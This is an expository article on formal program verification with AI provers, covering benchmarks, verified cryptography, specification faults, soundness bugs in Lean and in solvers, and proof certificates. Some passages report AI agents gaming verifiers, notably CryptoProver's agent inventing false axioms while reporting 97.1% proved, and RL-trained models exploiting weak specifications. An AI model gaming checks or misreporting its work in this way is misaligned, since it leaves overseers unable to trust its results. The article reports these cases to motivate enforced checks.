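All five guesses are true on entry, when r is x and q is 0. Houdini then assumes all five at the start of a pass and checks which are still true at the end. A pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so r = x and q = 0 fail. The guess q ≤ 1 holds in this round only because Houdini assumed q = 0. In the second round it no longer assumes that, so a pass can take q from 1 to 2, and q ≤ 1 fails too. The third round removes nothing, so the two remaining guesses are invariants, and they are enough to prove the program correct. Houdini never accepts a false invariant, but it can find only what is on the list, and a list made from simple templates would probably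 not include x = r + y·q.

Abstract interpretation calculates invariants of a form chosen in advance, for example a range for each variable. If a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 1 while i < 100, the range of i is 0 to 0 on entry, 0 to 1 after one pass, and 0 to 2 after two. To avoid going through all hundred passes, the tool widens the range to "i is at least 0", which every further pass preserves. The loop condition allows a pass to begin only if i is at most 99, so each pass ends with i at most 100, and the tool narrows the range to 0 to 100. This works well for ranges but cannot produce an invariant of a different form, such as "every element so far is at most ub".

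Language models are not limited to a list or a form. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, in which a model writes the specification, the program and the invariants for a verifier built inside Lean. One task is to decide whether an array is a rotated sorted array, such as [4, 1, 2, 3]. The program counts the places where an element is larger than the next one (the first element counts as next after the last) and returns true if there is at most one. The main invariant is that the counter equals the number of such places among the first i positions. The model also wrote the obvious facts that verifiers need, such as that i never exceeds the length of the array. The tool can test invariants on random inputs before anyone tries to prove them.

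Even with good invariants, some formulas may be too hard for a solver. In another example from Feng and colleagues, a program tests whether a number is prime by trying divisors up to its square root. The verifier produces 15 formulas and proves 14 automatically. The remaining formula is a fact of number theory, that a number above 1 is prime if it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. A person can prove it in Lean or leave it to an AI prover.

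### Proofs by language models

In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 such specifications. One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of zeros and ones. The postcondition is that the result is a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of the two input values.

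On most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each one. A script rejected known tricks, such as "assume false".

| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The success rates exclude defective tasks and 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny because Verus programs use machine integers, which can overflow, and that models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. On an older benchmark, where models only add hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

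They also read a random sample of the successful solutions. In about a quarter of these, the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require, because the specification was too weak (roughly 9% of the sample) or poorly translated from another language (another 15%).

The three languages had different tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses matching contracts, written by experts in all three languages, for the same 77 textbook algorithms. These tasks are harder than most earlier ones. For example, inserting an element into a red-black tree rearranges the tree locally, but the proof has to show that the whole tree stays balanced. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. In Dafny it could work mostly on the logic, and its pass rate nearly tripled over 15 rounds of repair.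 In Verus, models often failed to write code that the tool could parse. In Lean, they had to find the individual proof steps and sometimes used lemmas that do not exist.

These scores count a solution only if another language model judged that it used the requested algorithm. Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's programs, about 15 percentage points more than the final score. Some of the solutions that the other model rejected had passed verification by using contradictory assumptions. Others used a simpler algorithm, for instance by leaving out the shortcut that makes a data structure fast. Dafny accepted these because the contracts did not include speed requirements.

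The Lean scores are already out of date. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) solved 76 of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, compared with 65 for the best earlier system. Most earlier systems split a hard goal into lemmas, then split any lemma they could not prove into smaller ones. Further splitting is wasted effort if the lemma is false or the whole plan is bad. In Maestro, each prover that fails returns the reason, and a coordinating model with access to the entire proof can then correct the lemma, discard part of the plan, or send the program back for repair if a counterexample shows that the code is wrong.

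### Signal's cryptography

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. Their tool, CryptoProver, received the contracts of the library's public functions and a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. An AI agent wrote everything in between, and Verus accepted the result. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Inc. Russia described the work as verifying Signal's protocol, a broader claim than the paper makes, and compared it with the five months that three specialists had needed. The contracts apparently came from that earlier human project, so the comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage.

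The agent also wrote contracts for internal procedures. The risk is limited because the verifier checks these contracts too. If an internal contract is too weak, the proof of a public function that depends on it fails. The public contracts and the trusted collection are the only parts the verifier cannot check, and the agent was not allowed to change them.

An early version of the tool shows why such a ban needs enforcement. After runs costing $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. An audit then found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false for some inputs. Five other proofs had caused proofs elsewhere to fail. The prompt had prohibited both, but no program checked for them. Sun and colleagues concluded that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is an automatic check that the agent cannot bypass. The final version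 has eight gates. One rejects new axioms, another rejects any change to the specification under proof, and a third stops the agent from retrieving the human proof from the project's history. With a fresh start, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

Google DeepMind verified parts of the Signal protocol with a system called AlphaProof Code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that this took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proof is about the compiled program for Arm processors. AI agents first defined what the processor's instructions do, then wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million showing that the instructions carry it out.

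Other projects report similar savings. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust code. Claude Opus 5 was the only model to finish each of seven hard proofs in a single session, and it was 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

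### How a specification can be wrong

The upper_bound function from the earlier sections works on 32-bit integers, so this program meets the same specification:

```
function upper_bound(a) returns ub
ensures  for all j:  0 <= j < len(a)  implies  a[j] <= ub

ub := 2147483647
```

No 32-bit integer is larger than 2,147,483,647, so the postcondition is true for every list. The proof does not even need an invariant.

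A stricter specification could rule this program out by also requiring ub to be an element of the list whenever the list is not empty. But then the original program fails too. It starts with ub = 0, so for the list [−3, −7] it returns 0, which is an upper bound but not an element. This is a mistake only if the author wanted the maximum rather than any upper bound, and we can't determine which from the program or the proof.

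A specification can go wrong in several ways. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that searches a sorted list a for a number k. The program should return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the right answer is 1. The table lists two of the paper's faulty specifications and adds two more.

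| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: it allows an output nobody wanted | If k is present, pos may be any position of k | A program that returns 3 verifies |
| Vacuous: no input meets the precondition | a is strictly increasing and contains k twice | Every program verifies |
| Over-strong: it excludes something that should be allowed | a[pos] = k, even if k is absent | No program verifies, since k = 24 has no permitted answer |
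| Wrong: it describes a different task | pos is the last position of k | A program that returns 3 verifies and a correct one fails |

An over-strong postcondition does little harm, because the proof fails and somebody investigates. An over-strong precondition is harder to notice. If a search program's precondition requires the list to be strictly increasing, a correct program still verifies, but the guarantee no longer covers lists with repeated elements. A verified caller that might pass such a list would fail its own proof, but nothing reveals the mistake if the caller is unverified. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, deliberately wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every incorrect one, but whose precondition rejected every input the program had to handle.

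### Faults in verified systems

Experts make these mistakes too. Fonseca and colleagues, cited by Silva and colleagues, examined three formally verified distributed systems (systems of computers cooperating over a network) and found faults in their specifications. One of the systems, IronFleet, was written in Dafny. Its program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the part that recognises repeated requests, the program still verified. If a client asks a bank's server to transfer $100, receives no reply and asks again, a system without that part might transfer $200.

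Another tool, IronSpec, uncovered ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each of them allowed an incorrect program to verify.

Benchmarks have the same problem, although their specifications are often treated as correct. Feng and colleagues found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, two Lean benchmarks. Such defects matter even more when developers train models on the verifier's verdicts. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its answers, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

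### Certificates of weakness and strength

Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. Their tool, DafnyCert, tries to determine whether a specification is weak.

To prove strength, the tool writes a small test procedure that calls the method twice with equal inputs and whose postcondition is that the two results are equal. Since Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's contract, a successful proof means that the contract alone determines the result. The proof may need a hint. For a method that adds neighbouring elements of a sequence, Dafny proved that the two results had equal elements but did not conclude by itself that the sequences were equal.

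If this attempt fails, DafnyCert looks for evidence that the specification is weak. It makes many altered copies of the method, called mutants, and keeps those that still verify. It then runs them and the original on random inputs that meet the precondition. If a mutant returns a different result from the original, the specification permits both results and is therefore weak.

One method in the benchmark calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its specification is labelled strong in the benchmark, but the postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 therefore also verifies, although the original method returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

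The tool settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods automatically. Silva and colleagues supplied certificates separately for the other 340, and the same checker accepted them. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. Many of these were extremely weak. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, 68.7% were exposed by the crudest kind of mutant, which replaces the whole method body with default results such as 0.

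The certificates contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' own labels. Among the single-method files that a language model had labelled strong, 252 of 359 specifications were weak. Human annotators did better, but in a set of 218 specifications they had labelled 19 weak ones as strong. These methods are short exercises, so the proportions may not apply to industrial code. A weak specification is not always a mistake, since a programmer may want to leave some choices open, as "upper bound" does.

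DafnyCert cannot detect when a specification describes the wrong task. For example, it counts "the last position of k" as strong because that specification permits only one output for each input, even if the task was different. The human-labelled set contained one specification of this kind.

### Can language models write the specification?

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model reads the problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The evaluator turns these into code it can run on examples, and counts the specification as correct only if it passes every test. Some tests check that the specification accepts valid inputs and right answers, and others that it rejects invalid inputs and wrong answers. Most of the rejection tests come from contestants, who earn credit on the site by finding inputs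 that break one another's programs.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8%, another leading model 51.1%, and three open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer, stronger models would probably do better. If the tests had included only correct answers, which a specification should accept, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%, so such tests alone miss many weak specifications.

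A model can also solve a problem that it fails to specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

### Ways to check a specification

Testing a specification on concrete examples takes the least effort of any check. For each example, LeetProof tests that the precondition accepts the input and that the postcondition accepts the expected output and no other. In the task about rotated arrays, the test for other outputs exposed a draft that required only "if the result is true, the array is sorted and rotated", which a program that always returns false would satisfy. But examples reveal only the faults that their author thought to look for, which is why the contestants' inputs were so useful.

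Mutation doesn't require expected answers, and it can use real bugs. Google DeepMind researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and AlphaProof Code proved that each faulty version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification covers those two kinds of error, but much weaker evidence that it covers errors nobody has made yet.

Someone still has to check that the specification matches what was intended, and both people and models overlook mismatches. GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 (about 26%) of 191 faulty specifications that it had written itself. Zhao and colleagues made review more precise on some of their hardest tasks by removing one clause of a specification at a time and showing what unwanted behaviour its removal would allow.

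The remaining method is to prove that one specification implies another. "The first position of k" implies "some position of k", but the converse fails. The counterexample pos = 3 satisfies the second specification but not the first. Nair and colleagues use proofs in both directions to compare a model's specification with a reference. This requires a trustworthy reference, and the two may still be equivalent if the prover fails to find a proof.

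Proving that one specification implies another is more useful when the first is long and the second is short. In the Signal project, for example, the experts specified security goals, such as protecting messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily controls a device. If someone tries to prove those goals from a detailed description of the program, the proof will fail if the description contains a mistake that undermines them. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on the goals, which are shorter.

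### Routine verification or false confidence

Many researchers expect AI to make verification routine. Martin Kleppmann predicted this in December 2025, as Brendan (2026) recounts in *leanstral and the economics of proof*. The argument is about cost. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Few companies could justify that expense, but many could afford a few dollars per line. Bursuc and colleagues imagine verification as the last step of an ordinary compiler, with people writing only specifications. Clark Barrett, one of CryptoProver's developers, told Cade Metz of The New York Times that the methods behind recent AI proofs in mathematics can also verify software. Barrett co-founded &Truth, a company based on this idea that has raised $70 million.

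June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI automates the specifications too. Inc. Russia reports their warning and one from Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis. Wilson's company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more defects in the verified code through its own tests. He adds that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. Antithesis sells testing, so Wilson has a commercial interest in pointing out the limits of proofs. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, calls verification an important defence that will not solve every problem.

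The 2026 results support the optimists on proofs. A year earlier, the best model failed more than four fifths of the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark, and Maestro has now solved nearly all of AlgoVeri's harder ones. But there is also good evidence for the warning about specifications, and the danger could grow as proofs become easier to produce. People who receive a finished proof overnight may never read the contract closely, so they may miss a weakness that they would have had many chances to notice if they had spent months on the proof.

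Verification will probably become routine first for software that already has a precise description independent of the code. CryptoProver's second project, for example, verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against a specification that people had written from the published internet standard. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. For most applications, somebody would first have to write the specification, and as Metz points out, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using the program.

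## What has to be trusted when a program is called verified

A program can fail even if its specification is right and the verifier has accepted it. The verifier proves something about the source text, but the outcome also depends on other software and on the machine. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to hold and that the proof does not itself check. For a tool such as Verus or Dafny, these are its main parts below the specification:

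| Part | Its job | What an error there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Translates the source into the verifier's own language | The proof is about a different program |
| Formula generator | Produces the verification conditions | A missing case lets a wrong program pass |
| Added axioms | Supply facts about sequences, memory or outside code | A contradiction makes every formula provable |
| Solver | Decides the formulas | A wrong "unsat" counts as a proof |
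| Compiler | Translates the source into machine code | The machine code behaves differently from the source |
| Runtime and libraries | Allocate memory, read files | A correct program crashes or overwrites its own data |
| Operating system | Loads the program, supplies its data | The program gets data or memory it should not have |
| Hardware | Executes the instructions | Correct instructions give a wrong result |

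An error in the verifier's front end, verification-condition generator, axioms or solver can make its verdict false. An error in the compiler or anything below it leaves the theorem about the source text true, but the running program may not behave as the source text specifies.

Verifiers also have bugs that make them fail to verify correct programs. These bugs waste a programmer's time but do not threaten soundness, because they do not let a wrong program through. Losavio and colleagues generated three million random programs in a small part of the Boogie language, ran them according to a formal semantics, and compared the results with those of the Boogie verifier. Boogie failed to verify a correct program in 65,332 cases (2%).

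### Bugs around verified code

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data below one gigabyte returns the original data. In April 2026 a programmer set a Claude agent to attack it, as told in To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on code it knew to be verified. The agent then ran fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes.

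The agent found no memory error in the verified code in 105 million runs over about 19 hours. This is partly because Lean manages memory automatically and checks array positions whether or not anyone proves theorems. The agent also found two bugs in the surrounding code.

One bug was in the module that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that module. It takes the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requests that much memory without checking the size, so a 156-byte archive whose header gives a size of several exabytes crashes the program.

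The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24, because each array has a 24-byte header. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then allocates only 23 bytes and may read far more data into that space, overwriting other data. This is the same kind of overflow as in the midpoint program, but the theorems about lean-zip don't cover it because they assume that the runtime is correct.

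The post describes a similar result for CompCert. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested the compiler on random programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### A false disproof that Lean accepted

Lean relies on a small kernel rather than a solver, but the kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that an AI had helped produce. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which anything follows. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the report.

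skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length from the developers' explanation. The bug concerned nested types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer container had a parameter that none of its parts used, that parameter disappeared along the way, so the kernel never checked what the definition had put there. An ill-formed expression in that position could lead to a proof of anything.

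Lean's front end does check these expressions, so ordinary source text could not trigger the bug. Triggering it took a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean is checking a project and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. A proof written in good faith is therefore very unlikely to have relied on the bug, but an imported library can contain a metaprogram. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used one to prove 0 = 1 on Lean's strictest setting, and advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs.

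Lean's independent kernels are meant to catch such bugs. Lean hosts a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, and disagreements between kernels expose errors. But Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, a kernel written in Rust. nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the disproof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted because of an unrelated bug. A fixed version of nanoda had come out about a week before the report. The official kernel's bug also affects a third kernel, lean4lean, whose developers had ported that part of the code. Independent kernels still helped, since the disproof needed two different bugs to pass both Lean and nanoda. They help only if they are up to date and their code is really separate.

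The fix makes the kernel check the arguments it used to skip. The developers then looked for related problems. The release notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel (Lean, 2026). Five fix soundness bugs, and two of those bugs could also let invalid proofs past comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. According to Lean, Patrick Hulin found one of the five with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers have promised more testing and more independent kernels. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", as Brossard quotes him. Other provers have had soundness bugs too, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions some in Isabelle.

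Lean users can also bypass the kernel for long calculations. The command native_decide compiles a test, runs it and accepts the result, so a proof that uses it depends on the compiler and on the fast versions of library functions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a fault in Lean's low-level function for cutting up strings. Lean accepted the resulting few lines as a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true but does not follow from them.

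### Proofs that the build skipped

libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust from the company Cryspen, which has verified many of its core modules in F*. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a bug in unverified code that substitutes for an instruction some processors lack. The code passed the wrong arguments, so the same seed produced different keys on different computers. In another case, a 32-bit counter for encrypted messages returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages. It then reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

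A specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, contained an error. One step multiplies a small number y by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest integer. To round, one adds half the divisor before dividing, then drops the remainder. For d = 4 and y = 1, this is (3329 + 8) / 16, which gives 208. The specification added 1664 instead of 8, which gives 312. Adding 1664 is right for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. The Rust code correctly returned 208.

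Nobody can prove that this code meets this specification, so trying to prove it would have exposed the mistake. But the build settings made F* accept, without a proof, the module that connects the two. They also made it accept a module with a false lemma, which claims that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The library's documentation listed this second module as fully verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that no automated run in the project ever switched on the full checks.

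The fourth error was in an axiom. F* cannot analyze a processor's special instructions, so developers describe them with axioms. According to Symbolic Software (2026), the axioms used for the signature standard ML-DSA described one multiplication incorrectly. Proofs that depend on such an axiom do not establish anything about the real processor.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied to the first findings before Symbolic Software published the faulty specifications. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust F*, the Rust compiler, the tool that translates Rust for F*, and the system libraries. He added that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. In nine years of work on an earlier library, HACL*, its developers twice found errors in specifications, while users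 more often found errors in the unverified C code around the verified parts. Bhargavan also warned that proofs about a program's results do not cover its timing. A compiler can turn code that always takes the same time into code whose running time depends on a secret, and an attacker might measure that time.

Symbolic Software sells security services and was in an open dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic above. The findings support Bhargavan's main point, because none of them is a wrong result from code whose proof F* had checked. But they contradict his statement that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it.

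### Wrong answers from solvers

Researchers look for soundness bugs in solvers by generating formulas whose answers they already know. Semantic fusion, a method Winterer, Zhang and Su published in 2020, creates such formulas by combining others with known answers. For example, x > 3 and y < 0 are each satisfiable. If z stands for x + y, then x is z − y, and "z − y > 3 and y < 0" must also be satisfiable, for instance with z = 3 and y = −1. A solver that answers "unsat" has a soundness bug. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that such tests have found dozens of these bugs, most of them in Z3.

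More soundness bugs have turned up since. Philipp's tests included a formula about a set B that is contained in {0, 1, 2, 3}, contains 0, and has four elements when joined with itself. Z3 returned "unsat", meaning that no such set exists, although {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all the conditions. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5. This bug could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data.

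These bugs are in features that most program verifiers do not use, so the risk for an ordinary proof is probably small. The risk is larger when an AI agent earns a reward for every program the verifier accepts, because the agent can also earn that reward by finding and exploiting such a bug.

### Why "unsat" needs a certificate

When a solver answers "sat", it can also give the values it found, and anyone can put them into the formula and check. After "unsat" there are no values to check. With two true/false variables one could try all four combinations, but with a thousand variables there are 2^1000. So the solver needs to provide a proof. For formulas built from true/false variables, a widely used format is LRAT, in which every step adds a new clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it. Philipp gives this example:

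```
1   x or y
2   x or not y
3   not x or y
4   not x or not y

5   x                 hint: 1, 2
6   (empty clause)    hint: 5, 3, 4
```

The first four lines are the formula. To check line 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 can then be true only if y is true, but this makes both parts of clause 2 false. So x must be true, and the checker adds line 5 to its set of clauses.

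Line 6 is the empty clause. It contains no alternatives, so nothing can make it true, and deriving it means that the formula is contradictory: no assignment satisfies all four clauses. The checker works through the hint in order. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 is false when both are true.

The checker did not have to search, because the hints specified which clause to use at each step. A program that only follows hints can be small enough to verify, and it can also be fast. Philipp's verified checker handled proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes and, on one processor thread, was about as quick as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker.

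Even simple checkers have had bugs. Philipp found that lrat-check accepts the empty clause with no hints, so it accepts a refutation of "x or y" and "not x or y", even though both are true whenever y is true. Another checker, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads 010 as variable 8 instead of variable 10 and finds a contradiction in a formula that has none.

### Certificates for numbers and functions

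A certificate from an SMT solver must also justify the steps that depend on a theory. For linear arithmetic, a list of multipliers is enough. Take these three facts:

```
2x + 3y <= 5
x >= 2
y >= 1
```

Multiplying the second fact by 2 and the third by 3 and adding the results gives 2x + 3y ≥ 7, which contradicts the first. The solver may have searched for a long time to find the multipliers 1, 2 and 3, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

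For uninterpreted functions, the certificate lists the equalities behind each conclusion, such as a = b for the step from p(a) to p(b). For a "for all" statement, it records which value the solver substituted, such as k for j in the proof about upper_bound. The checker makes the same substitution and compares the results. In the format Philipp designed for Z3, the solver marks any step it cannot justify as a hole, and the checker rejects any certificate whose proof depends on a hole.

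A valid certificate can prove something other than what the user asked. Solvers accept scripts that add facts and later withdraw them, but the solver Sundance, whose certificates were meant to make its answers checkable, ignored the withdrawals. Given a script that asserts x = 1, withdraws it and then asserts x = 2, Sundance answered "unsat" and produced a correct proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. A checker therefore has to read the original script rather than rely on the solver's version of it. Philipp reported the bug in November 2026, and Sundance's developers plan to fix it.

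### Checking each translation

A certificate shows that a formula has no solution, but not that the generator produced the right formula. Gladshtein and Leino's proof about B3 covers the generator once and for all, but such a proof does not automatically extend to the version people run.

Translation validation instead checks each run of the generator. Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers did this for part of the Boogie language in 2021. For a given program, their method produces an Isabelle proof that the program is correct if the final formula is valid. The proof covers the steps from the removal of loops to that formula. Bugs in the generator that the program does not trigger have no effect on the verdict. If a bug does make the translation of this program unsound, the proof fails and the user finds out. Losavio and colleagues mention similar work on Viper's translation into Boogie.

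The same idea works for compilers. Rhee, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Peregrine*, built a tool that compares a program for network devices before and after compilation, and discards the result unless it can prove the two behave alike. They proved in the Rocq proof assistant that the comparison is correct. But the tool sends its formulas to Z3, so a wrong "unsat" from Z3 could still let a faulty compilation through.

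### Certifying a whole verifier

Philipp combined certificates and translation validation for Verus. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. The agents extended Z3 to write certificates and built two separate checkers for them, one generated from a proof in Isabelle and one verified with Verus. They also built a tool that recalculates each formula from Verus's last intermediate language and compares it with the text Z3 received.

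The test covered 20 Rust packages, 17 with small examples and three with the verified checkers themselves. Verus sent 3,726 queries to Z3 for them. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and a separate verified procedure for bit-vectors handled the other 16. The comparison of formulas succeeded for every query. All this took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had needed. The results do not predict how the method would do on other people's code, because Philipp and the agents wrote the examples, some to prepare for designing the certificate format.

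A user of this system no longer has to trust Z3 for these queries, but must still trust Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, some unverified programs that read input files, the code that prints the verdict, and about 5,000 lines of specifications. Almost all the agents used the same AI model, so they may have made the same mistakes in parts that no prover checks. In one case, two programs read a specially written symbol differently, and the system certified a false claim until a separate reviewing agent noticed the error.

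Verus's front end also remains in the trusted base, and Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version used. In two, Verus accepts a recursive type whose circular definition permits false proofs. In the third, it treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal. Each bug lets someone prove a false postcondition without using any suspicious command. Certificates cannot catch these bugs, because the formula sent to Z3 is unsatisfiable. Philipp concludes that checking this part of the translation would require a formal semantics of the source language.

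## What a trained network computes

Rust verifiers lack an official definition of the language they work on. A trained network is a far simpler program than most Rust code, and over the real numbers its whole semantics can fit on a few lines. This network has two inputs, a middle layer of two ReLU neurons and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

At most one of the two neurons is above zero, so y is the distance between x1 and x2. For x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.2, h1 is 0.7, h2 is 0 and y is 0.7. A solver can work with this once each max becomes a choice between two cases:

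```
     ( (x1 - x2 >= 0 and h1 = x1 - x2)  or  (x1 - x2 < 0 and h1 = 0) )
and  ( (x2 - x1 >= 0 and h2 = x2 - x1)  or  (x2 - x1 < 0 and h2 = 0) )
and  y = h1 + h2
```

A larger ReLU network only adds more lines like these. Its weights are fixed after training, so the formula never multiplies two variables and stays within linear real arithmetic, which is decidable. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If x1 ≥ x2, then y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x1 < x2, the same argument works with x1 and x2 swapped.

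This proof is about a function on real numbers. The deployed program uses finite-precision arithmetic, so it may compute a different function.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Networks commonly run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Around 100,000,000 the format can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000  =  0
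(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

A neuron with weights 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and bias 1 performs this calculation when both its inputs are 1. It outputs 1 if the program adds the bias last, and 0 if the program adds the bias right after the first product.

Neurons in practical networks often add hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the library and the hardware. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five methods the PyTorch library can use to compute a convolution, a layer that applies the same few weights at every position of an image. Two run on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The five methods' results usually differed slightly after a single layer.

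Rounding can change the properties of even a single function. SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), is a non-linear activation function that some networks use in place of ReLU. Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. At the larger x, the denominator rounds up, which makes the quotient smaller.

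### Robustness proofs that fail on the machine

Jia and Rinard used such differences to refute proofs of local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of one example. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just accepted it as robust, then used the verifier to find a permitted neighbour for which the highest score barely exceeded the second highest. Finally, they changed that neighbour's pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1, until PyTorch chose another class.

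They tried this on 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs with each of the five implementations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest but least precise convolution method accounted for 32 of the 82. These images are at the edge of robustness by design, so the figures do not indicate how often an ordinary proof is wrong.

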